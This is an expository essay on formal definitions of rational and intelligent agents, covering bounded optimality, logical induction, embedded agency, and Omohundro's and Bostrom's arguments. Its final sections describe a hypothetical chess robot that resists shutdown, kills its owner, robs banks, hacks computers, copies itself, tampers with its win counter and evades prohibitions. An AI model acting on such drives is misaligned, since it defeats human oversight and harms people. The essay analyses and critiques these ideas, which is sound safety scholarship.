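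The British statistician I. J. Good called the ordinary principle of maximising expected utility type I rationality. He defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". An agent that follows type II rationality has to reason about its own reasoning, which AI researchers call metareasoning.

Suppose a chess program estimates that move A is worth 0.60 and move B is worth 0.50, on a scale where a certain win is worth 1. Searching further into B has a 20% chance of raising its estimate to 0.70 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.45. The program would switch to B only in the first case, where it would gain 0.10. The search is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. If the time the search would take is worth more than that, the program should play A now. If the search could not raise B's estimate above 0.60, it would be worth nothing, however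 much it revealed about B, because it could not change the move.

### From the best action to the best program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compared four standards of rationality that AI researchers might aim for. They wanted a property that a designer could prove a system has and that would be worth having in practice.

Perfect rationality fails as a definition of intelligence because no system achieves it outside trivial environments. Calculative rationality is easier to achieve, because it only requires a system to eventually return the action that would have been best when it started computing. Many AI programs were calculatively rational, but a chess program of this kind may take 10^50 times too long to move.

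Metalevel rationality is Russell and Subramanian's reading of Good's type II rationality. A metalevel rational system finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision. With a time limit for each move, a metalevel rational chess program would search whichever lines led it to the best move it could find in time. But working out which lines to search also takes computation, and is often harder than choosing the move. Good proposed a fairly simple procedure for chess, which was nearly practical but far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian concede that he may have meant something broader than the right amount of thought for each separate decision.

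Their own candidate is bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does best, on average, among all the programs its machine can run. The program may or may not reason about its own reasoning. Either way, its score already reflects the time it spends, so the definition doesn't need a separate calculation of how much to think.

The formal change is small. Let E be a set of environments, each with a probability, and let V be the average utility an agent achieves across them.

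- Perfect rationality: out of all policies π, choose the one with the highest V(π, E).
- Bounded optimality: out of all programs l that machine M can run, choose the one with the highest V(l, M, E).

Every program running on a machine produces some policy, but most policies cannot be produced by any program on that machine, partly because programs take time to run. If a program is still calculating when the next perception arrives, its inaction in the meantime is part of its policy. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but in a tournament it would run out of time first, so its policy there would be to make no move and lose.

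Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. The number of possible programs is about 2 to the power of 67 million. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected result at chess against a given population of grandmasters. Some program therefore always meets this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality.

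### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that has three procedures for making the same decision. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected utility of the action it recommends. The first takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the second 5 seconds and 0.5, and the third 7 seconds and 0.7. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best procedure it has finished, and it gets zero utility if it has finished none.

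With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the best program is the third procedure alone, which is worth 0.7. Running the first procedure beforehand would delay the third until 9 seconds, past the deadline.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The third procedure alone finishes in time only if the deadline falls after 7 seconds, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the machine runs all three in order, the first finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The third procedure adds nothing because it would not finish until 14 seconds.

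| Program | Value with a deadline of 8 seconds | Value with a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First procedure alone | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Second alone | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third alone | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| First, then second | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three in order | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second procedure alone does as well as the longer programs under the uncertain deadline, because the benefit of an early answer exactly offsets the loss from delaying a better one. If the first procedure were quicker, running both would be better than running the second alone. For example, if the first took 1 second, running it before the second procedure would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30.

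Russell and Subramanian then simulated a machine that sorts mail. It reads the handwritten postcode on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives, or else reject the letter. They gave it 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that slower networks were more accurate. An algorithm chose the best sequence of networks for each pattern of arrivals. They compared this sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, using the network that would finish in time for 50% of letters and using the one that would finish in time for 90%.

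The machine did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% with no extra hardware. The sequence's performance also hardly changed as arrival times became more variable, since it usually had an answer ready when a letter came early. The 90% rule did badly when letters came fast, and the 50% rule did badly when they came slowly. The accuracies came from an assumed formula, so the 7% gain illustrates the method and is not a forecast for a real post office.

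The designer need not know the procedures' qualities in advance. Russell and Subramanian proved that errors in learning the procedures and estimating their quality have a limited effect. For example, if each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible for its running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

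### Allowing for a faster machine

A slight change in a machine's speed can change which program is best for it, so it is hard to build a general theory on strict bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian took a remedy from the theory of algorithms, where researchers ignore constant factors. In that field, a sorting method whose running time grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of items, is a real advance over one whose running time grows in proportion to n², but a method that is only twice as fast at every size is not.

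They also call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a number k such that the program, on a machine k times faster, does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses worst-case performance and must hold in all environments above some level of complexity, with the same k however complex they become. Such a program is basically along the right lines, since a fixed speed-up makes up for its faults, but the guarantee would have little practical value if k were a billion.

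The looser standard makes it possible to build a good program without knowing the deadline. Such a program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing at first, then runs the first procedure twice, and then runs the third. On a machine four times faster, this takes 2.75 seconds and yields an action of quality 0.7. On the original machine, the best program for the uncertain deadline has reached a quality of only 0.5 after 7 seconds. Whatever the deadline, the doubling program on the faster machine yields an action at least as good as that program does on the original machine.

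The program still needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a deadline, it can stop when it receives a signal that the deadline has arrived. If each second of computation instead reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount, the program needs an aspiration level, and it stops at the first answer that is good enough. This is satisficing, which Simon proposed as an alternative to optimising, but here it is part of a design that is optimal up to a constant factor.

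### What bounded optimality measures

An obvious objection to this standard is that nobody can find the best program. Even when programs are simple lists of procedures, n procedures give up to 2^n lists worth considering, and no shortcut works for some patterns of deadlines. For chess on an 8-megabyte computer, the search is hopeless. Legg and Hutter, whose measure faces the same objection, could reply that a definition need not be computable. That reply is more awkward for Russell and Subramanian, who had rejected perfect rationality partly because it gave engineers little guidance. They expected learning to play a large part in finding good programs. The standard is still useful for comparing programs, because an engineer can run two on the same machine and see which does better.

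Bounded optimality also depends on the machine. A thermostat whose hardware can hold only one program is bounded-optimal by default, while a large computer running a poor program is not, even if it can do far more than the thermostat. Bounded optimality therefore measures how well a program uses its machine. Measuring how intelligent the machine and program are together still requires a measure of achievement such as V or Legg and Hutter's Υ.

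Taking a machine's limits into account helps with two earlier puzzles. It supports McCarthy's complaint about chess programs, because if a program wastes computation, a better one probably exists for the same machine. It also rules out the enormous lookup table that scores highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, because only programs that fit in the machine's memory are candidates.

Finally, the designer has to supply the environments and their probabilities. The mail sorter's best sequence for one pattern of arrivals may be a poor choice for another. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem when they chose weights for every computable environment. It is easier for a designer with one job in mind, who may have data on that job. An agent that has to handle unpredictable conditions may have no lasting best program. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a small agent that learns would have to keep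 rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

Steve Omohundro, who studies which goals advanced AI systems would tend to share, expects real systems to be "rationally-shaped", approximating perfect rationality as closely as their resources allow. The AI researcher Pei Wang instead includes working with too little knowledge and too few resources in the definition of intelligence.

### People and language models

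Psychologists have applied similar ideas to human thought. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) gives the common formula for the value of a mental program π, V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U(π) measures how well the program does its task and C(π) measures the resources it uses. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a version in which researchers ask which biologically possible mind would do a task best, then compare that mind's behaviour with people's.

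Anchoring is one of the standard applications. People who estimate a quantity by starting from some number and adjusting it tend to stop too close to where they started. Suppose the starting guess is off by 16, each round of adjustment halves the remaining error, and a round is worth the effort only if it removes more than 3. The first round removes 8 and the second removes 4, but a third would remove only 2, so the best policy is to stop after two. This leaves an error of 4 in the direction of the starting guess, which would look like a bias to an observer who ignored the effort.

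Icard reports several objections. One is that finding the strategy that best balances performance against computation is often as hard as solving the original problem, and evolution has no obvious way around this difficulty. Another is that having to work out how much to think before thinking could lead to an infinite regress, because people would also have to work out how much to think about that. Icard replies that V(π) is a standard that an outside observer applies, and that people don't have to calculate it themselves. The best program sometimes involves no deliberation at all.

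This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't show that human minds are close to optimal. Simon doubted that they were and thought their solutions to hard problems were often arbitrary. Researchers can also make almost any mistake look optimal if they can freely choose how much effort to assume thinking takes, much as observers can make a stone look intelligent if they can freely choose its objective. The anchoring explanation is convincing only if researchers can estimate the effort of each adjustment from something other than the bias itself, such as how long people take to answer.

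A related puzzle is how to judge someone who thinks for a sensible length of time and then makes a bad choice. According to *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022), philosophers commonly respond either by lowering the standard for the choice or by counting it as rational because the deliberation was. Thorstad argues for judging deliberation and choice separately, so that rational deliberation can lead to an irrational choice. The puzzle is less pressing for machines under bounded optimality, which evaluates a whole program over many situations rather than each choice.

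Less computation sometimes leads to better results. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that statistical models that give every factor the same weight predicted outcomes better than clinicians' intuition. On small data sets, such models also commonly predict better than models with fitted weights. Limits on computation can also change which strategies are rational when agents interact. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. If players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are simple machines with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds.

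Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they face Good's problem with every question. Suppose that 1,000 more words of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 98% to 99% on an easy question and from 30% to 60% on a hard one. If a correct answer scores 1 point and the extra words lose 0.05, they are worth writing only for the hard question. Developers can train a model to reason longer only when it helps enough by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a penalty for length. This objective has the same form as Icard's formula. Developers still have to choose the penalty, which should be very different for a live conversation and a search for a mathematical proof, and the model has to judge how hard a question is before working through it.

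### Being unsure about mathematics

Limited computation affects beliefs as well as actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage noticed an odd consequence of the theory of probability he had helped to develop. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

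The problem arises because the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even though someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give the claim a probability of about 10%.

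Ordinary uncertainty is about facts that one has to observe, such as how a coin landed. Uncertainty about the digit could be removed just by thinking. A perfectly rational agent never has this second kind of uncertainty, since it already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Real agents have it constantly, for example whenever they run a program without knowing what it will output.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker can set up such bets against someone who hasn't worked out a digit of π just by working it out first. Avoiding every bet of this kind would take complete knowledge of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner while risking a limited amount.

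"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner will buy or sell the share at a price equal to its probability for the statement. A slow process proves one theorem after another while traders buy and sell each day. The time a trader takes to compute its orders on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. If no such trader can exploit the market, the reasoner is a logical inductor.

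Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most about $50 by then. From then on, each new share costs 50 cents and pays $1, so the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake. It also can't forever price a statement at 40 cents and its double negation, which means the same thing, at 60 cents, because a trader could buy the first and sell the second for a certain gain of 20 cents each time.

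Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines more and more traders into a single large one and each day looks for prices at which that trader has no reason to trade. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Without this requirement, a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" might have no stable price. Below 50 cents it would be true and everyone would buy, while at 50 cents or above it would be false and everyone would sell. With smooth orders, there is a price at which buying and selling balance.

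Many good reasoning habits follow from this one criterion. If late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. It learns that two statements exclude each other before it has worked out which one is false. It often recognises a pattern in mathematical truths long before anyone has proved the individual cases. In the limit, its probabilities obey all the usual laws.

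Much of this happens only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs. The criterion also places no constraint on any finite stretch of time, so a market would still satisfy it if random numbers replaced the prices on the first million days. Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics in a principled way, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular machine is reasoning well at a given time.

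### Choosing without knowing everything

Logical induction covers what to believe, but an agent also has to act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to a binary digit of π, 0 or 1, that is too far along for anyone to compute. Standard decision theory recommends computing the digit and choosing that payment if the digit is 1. An agent that cannot compute it would sensibly take the 0.6, because the digit is worth 0.5 on average, and a theory of bounded rationality should explain why.

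To maximise expected utility, an agent needs to know what would happen under options it doesn't take. Logical induction gives no reliable way to learn this, so taking probabilities from a logical inductor isn't enough. Choosing at random some of the time would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require random choices. They base their theory only on rewards the agent actually receives.

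Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers many hypotheses about how to act. Each hypothesis specifies an option to choose and the reward to expect from it. The agent also estimates its own reward, and it must meet two conditions.

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

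Suppose each round offers a choice between a certain payment x, which varies, and a new remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. The reward always equals the promise, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. In tests it earns 0.5 on average, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 0.5, and the first condition requires its rewards to match them. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can earn that much only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above it. It therefore learns to take a certain payment of 0.6 over the digit.

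Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. Hypotheses bid by promising rewards, but none can promise more than its current wealth. The winner determines the action, pays the amount it promised and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth, but a small regular allowance ensures that it can eventually bid again.

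This approach gives a general recipe for building agents, whereas bounded optimality requires the best program for a given machine, which is usually impossible to find. The disadvantage is that the agent may behave foolishly for an arbitrarily long, though finite, time before it learns. It also aims only at the reward from the current decision and ignores how its choice affects later ones. Another drawback is that an agent that has to consider every hypothesis a computer can run within a certain time limit generally needs somewhat more computing time than any of them.

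### Agents inside their environments

Every formal definition so far separates the agent from its environment, with perceptions passing to the agent and actions passing to the environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that this simplification is not harmless. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is much smaller than her world and made of the same material as the rest of it, and her own thinking is part of what happens in it.

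"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. AIXI is like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, but AIXI isn't computable, so none of those environments can contain an AIXI. Its guarantees generally assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Emmy can't make that assumption, because a complete model of her world would have to include a complete model of herself, which wouldn't fit in her head. More memory wouldn't help, since the model would then have to include the extra memory.

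Self-knowledge also makes it hard to compare actions. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. To choose, it has to consider what would happen if it took each one. But if it can prove from its own program that it will take the $10, then "I take the $5" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. Using conditional probability doesn't help, because calculating the expected utility given that the agent takes the $5 requires dividing by the probability that it does, which is zero.

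Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more.

To see why, suppose there were a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because the agent never takes the $10. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and this is provable in the agent's logic. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement itself.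 The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

One remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally at random, so that it learns from experience what the $10 is worth. This often works, but the results of taking an action unpredictably may differ from the results of taking it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose employer can read the guard's program. A rare random theft might be profitable, because the employer couldn't foresee it and might not punish it. But if the guard learned from this to steal whenever it could, the employer would see that in the program and wouldn't hire the guard.

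A designer standing outside the problem can test programs on the choice between the two bills and keep one that takes the $10. Bounded optimality works this way, and so does Russell's definition, since an observer can judge whether a machine's actions tend to achieve its objectives without knowing how the machine compares those actions. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the designer has already solved most of the problem by dividing the world into an agent and everything else. People have no trouble choosing the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to have any, but they argue that nobody has a satisfactory general account of what people are doing when they choose it.

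The division between agent and environment is also sometimes unclear from the outside. Two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences will make the same decision. One could treat each robot as an agent and its twin as part of the environment, or treat the program as a single agent that acts in two places. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first view favours betrayal, because each robot does better by betraying, whatever the other does. The second favours cooperation, because the robots will act alike and both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The robots' utility functions are the same on either view, so maximising expected utility doesn't determine which action is rational until someone decides what counts as the agent.

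## Omohundro and Bostrom: intelligence in the service of any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both think of intelligence as skill in achieving goals, whatever the goals are, and conclude that it could be dangerous. A machine that plans very well could do enormous harm while pursuing a trivial goal. Omohundro bases this conclusion on the argument that machines able to improve themselves will come close to perfect rationality. Bostrom relies on a weaker premise, that an intelligent machine will usually identify what would help it achieve its goals.

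### Omohundro's definitions and formula

Omohundro gave his first definition of an intelligent system at a conference in Memphis in 2008. Such a system, he said in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition allows any goal and any kind of system, including neural networks and theorem provers. His later book chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), defines intelligent systems as those that choose their actions to achieve specified goals using limited resources.

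Under a strict reading of the 2008 wording, an intelligent system must choose the best available action every time, which no real chess program does. The 2012 wording drops "most likely" and mentions limited resources, so a system can be intelligent if it does well with the resources it has. In a post on the Self-Aware Systems website, Omohundro explained that the limit matters because many tasks that seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. For example, a program could find a proof of any provable theorem by trying all possible proofs in order of length.

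Omohundro still uses perfect rationality as a reference point. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives a formula for it. At each of N time steps, a system receives a sensation s and then takes an action a. Its utility function U rates whole sequences of sensations, and its beliefs P give the probability of each sequence of sensations for each sequence of actions. At time t, the rational action is the one that maximises

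Σ U(s₁, …, s_N) × P(s₁, …, s_N | a₁, …, a_N)

The sum covers every possible series of future sensations, given what has already happened and assuming that the system will also choose its later actions rationally. It is the standard model's sum of probability times utility, except that an outcome is now everything the system will ever sense. AIXI has a similar form, with beliefs that give simpler environments more probability.

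The formula takes far too much computation to evaluate directly. If there are A possible actions and S possible sensations at each step, there are A^N sequences of actions and S^N sequences of sensations over N steps, and the work grows in proportion to N·S^N·A^N. Ten steps with ten sensations and ten actions would require 10 × 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^21 computational steps. A computer that performed a billion of them a second would need about 32,000 years. Adding one more time step would multiply the work by 110.

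Omohundro nevertheless expects designers to follow the formula as closely as they can when the stakes are high. His example is Israel's Iron Dome, which fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, at $50,000 per interceptor. If an interception works 90% of the time, it is worth attempting only when the missile would otherwise do more than about $111,000 of expected harm, so the system should ignore a crude rocket heading for an empty field. A system with no consistent exchange rate between harm and money might spend $100,000 to prevent a small harm one day and refuse to spend it to prevent a larger one the next. People would die needlessly, so a designer would want to remove the inconsistency.

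### From constant action to full rationality

Real systems can't compute the full formula, so Omohundro turned to rationally-shaped systems, which come as close to it as their resources allow. His model starts with a fully rational shaper, which has its own utility function and beliefs. The shaper chooses among the finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states, that fit within given limits on memory and time. Each sensation moves an automaton from one state to another, and each state has an action attached. The shaper picks the automaton whose actions have the highest expected utility according to the shaper's utility function and beliefs.

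This model is close to bounded optimality, but it adds an explicit shaper, whose purposes need not appear anywhere inside the machine. In Omohundro's examples, evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape companies to make profits, and parents shape children to fit into society. A self-improving machine shapes itself.

The model helps a little in deciding whether *E. coli*'s objective is to obtain glucose or to follow glucose trails. On Omohundro's account, both are means to survival and replication. But evolution doesn't really have a utility function or beliefs, so an observer who treats it as a rational shaper still has to choose which utility function and beliefs to assign to it.

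As computational resources grow, the best kind of automaton changes. Omohundro illustrates each of the early stages with a toy world in which that stage's design is good enough.

| Design | A world where it suffices |
|---|---|
| Constant action | A line with food at the left end and an electric shock at the right. The best policy is always to move left. |
| Stimulus and response | A grid with food in the centre and shocks around the edge. The system senses which side of the centre it is on and moves the other way. |
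| Simple learning | Two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. The system tries both for a while, then keeps to the one that seems better. |
| Deliberation | One of many complicated worlds, too many to store a response for every situation. The system works out which world it is in, then plans using a model of that world. |

With still more computation, a system benefits from reasoning about its own reasoning, for instance to decide how long to spend on a problem. The next stage is a self-improving system, which can model and redesign every part of itself. The last stage is a fully rational system, which has no reason to improve its reasoning further.

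Utility never falls as resources increase, because a system can leave the extra resources unused. It usually rises more and more slowly, since a little computation captures the broad structure of an environment and more computation only refines it. Omohundro uses these diminishing returns to explain why insects survive alongside mammals. Suppose a small brain gives an animal 10 units of utility, while a large brain would give it 12 but need extra food that reduces utility by 3. The small brain is the better design for that animal's way of life, though the large one might be better in a more complex environment.

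### How exploitable systems lose resources

Omohundro claims that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will become rational, whatever it was like at first, and not just systems like missile defence, whose designers have an obvious reason to make them rational. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern can't establish this alone, because it applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, and a system with a complicated history may not. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) therefore replaced the axioms with what he calls vulnerabilities, meaning anything that makes a system use up resources without any benefit by its own standards.

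The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Chicago, it drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and is ready to set off again. It prefers each city to the one it just left, but each loop leaves it in the same place with less fuel. Unlike the victim of a money pump, this agent loses resources even if nobody else is involved.

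Other vulnerabilities concern uncertainty. Suppose an agent thinks that each of the two horses in a race has a 60% chance of winning. For each horse, it would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if that horse wins. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whichever horse wins. Omohundro calls this a Dutch bet. He says that a system with no vulnerabilities of any kind must act as if it maximised expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

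That result describes a system that has already lost its vulnerabilities. To predict that real systems will lose theirs, Omohundro has to identify some pressure that removes them. Competitors exert such pressure, since bookmakers look for people with inconsistent beliefs and predators look for prey with foolish habits. But competitors put pressure only on mistakes they are currently exploiting. When Omohundro was younger, a bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew into it for hours, returning every day for a month. If shiny bumpers had been common while the species evolved, the birds that ignored them would have had more offspring, and the habit would have died out.

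A self-improving machine could do better than evolution because it could search its own design for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to fix every mistake it finds, provided the repair is "not too expensive in terms of resources". This process approaches perfect rationality. He later called rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

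Nobody has proved that self-improving minds approach the best rational design for their computational resources, and Omohundro presented the idea as a conjecture in slides from 2011. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argued that the exploitation argument fails as it stands, partly because nobody has found a sure-loss argument for the continuity axiom.

An agent can also repair an inconsistency in more than one way. The agent that drives in circles could stop by giving up any one of its three preferences. If it gave up preferring Chicago to Memphis, Memphis would become its favourite city, but if it gave up preferring Memphis to New York, its favourite would be New York. Avoiding waste doesn't favour either repair. At most, then, the argument implies that a self-improving machine will end up with some consistent set of goals, without determining which.

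### The chess robot

Omohundro's best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would protect itself and make money without being told to, because both lead to more wins.

Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it. Resisting would take time in which it could have won 100 games, and would work only 5% of the time. Resisting is then worth 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 expected wins, while letting the owner unplug it is worth none. If the robot thought the owner would keep trying, it would have a reason to kill the owner, since its utility function doesn't penalize murder.

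Omohundro's chess robot would also resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. To play better, it would improve its own algorithms and break into other computers to run them. It would copy itself if games won by copies counted towards its goal. It could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it would have a reason to rob banks. Omohundro compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess.

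He calls these tendencies drives. A drive, in his sense, is a tendency that a system will act on unless something in its goals explicitly opposes it. A system can ignore a drive, but doing so has a cost. In 2007 he listed four:

- Efficiency, or doing more with the same resources.
- Self-preservation, including protection of the utility function.
- Acquisition of more resources.
- Creativity, or finding new ways to produce utility.

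Some effects of these drives are benign. The efficiency drive would lead a system to balance its resources between its parts. If a body would benefit more from extra space for the heart than for the lungs, a better design would enlarge the heart and shrink the lungs until extra space was equally useful in both. A system could allocate its memory by the same rule, keeping a full record of an encounter with a tiger and discarding events that will never matter again. Omohundro thinks the creativity drive could produce things like music, love and poetry.

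When Omohundro presented the argument, many people in the audience rejected it angrily. Some shouted at him, and others accused him of treating machines as if they were human. He replied in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) by stating each drive as a simple conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help, then the system should try to get more resources. This answers the charge fairly well, because the conditional doesn't depend on human emotions or evolution. But it does assume that the machine has the right kind of goal and can work out how resources would serve it. Omohundro seems confident that most real systems would meet these conditions, but the conditional gives no reason to think so.

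The robot's behavior also depends on the exact wording of its goal. If it counts only games won by its original program on its original hardware, it has good reason to protect both. If it counts good chess played by any machine, it might accept replacement by a better player. Omohundro thinks it would still usually protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to chess than of another machine's. And if its utility function refers to an internal register that records its wins, it can simply increase the number in the register without playing. Defining the goal this way repeats the mistake of rewarding a vacuum cleaner for the dirt it picks up.

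Adding prohibitions doesn't get rid of a drive. Each one blocks one way to satisfy it, and a good planner will look for another. Suppose the robot has learned to rob people at cash machines, so its designers give it a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of one. It still has a use for money, so it robs people eleven feet away. If they make it averse to taking things by force, it may hire someone else to do it.

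Omohundro's 2011 slides list theorems that rational systems won't change their utility functions and will resist shutdown. The theorems assume that the mind is outside its environment, that its utility depends only on the environment, and that modifying itself reduces its utility. The first assumption fits poorly with shutdown, because a machine that someone can unplug is part of its environment, like Emmy in Demski and Garrabrant's example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described the earlier arguments for the drives as "primarily philosophical" and built a formal model of them, which Omohundro welcomed as a great start.

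He had also recognised exceptions to the rule that systems preserve their goals. A machine whose utility depended on the contents of its own utility function might do best by rewriting it. A machine very short of resources might delete the parts it rarely needed, to save storage. The third exception involves other agents. If a machine visibly adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, its threats become credible and may deter attackers, even though carrying them out would leave it worse off. A machine facing defeat might also accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction.

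### Bostrom on intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, begins by warning against assuming that other minds must resemble ours. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Old science fiction magazines showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses because their artists assumed that such aliens would find women attractive. An alien might care about food, injury or its offspring because it evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

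Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Under this definition, a stronger arm doesn't make a robot more intelligent, as it can under Russell's wording. But Bostrom's definition provides no way to measure the skill, whereas achievement can at least be counted.

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where each point represents an agent. His orthogonality thesis is that almost all of these agents could exist in principle, so a very intelligent agent could have nearly any final goal, including a stupid one.

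The word "almost" covers several exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal may have to be connected to how an agent makes decisions to count as the agent's own, and that connection also takes some processing power. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and change what it wanted as a result. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override anything it learned about the good. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring the relevant beliefs. Or it might have nothing like human beliefs and desires,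 yet still be able to pursue any goal very effectively.

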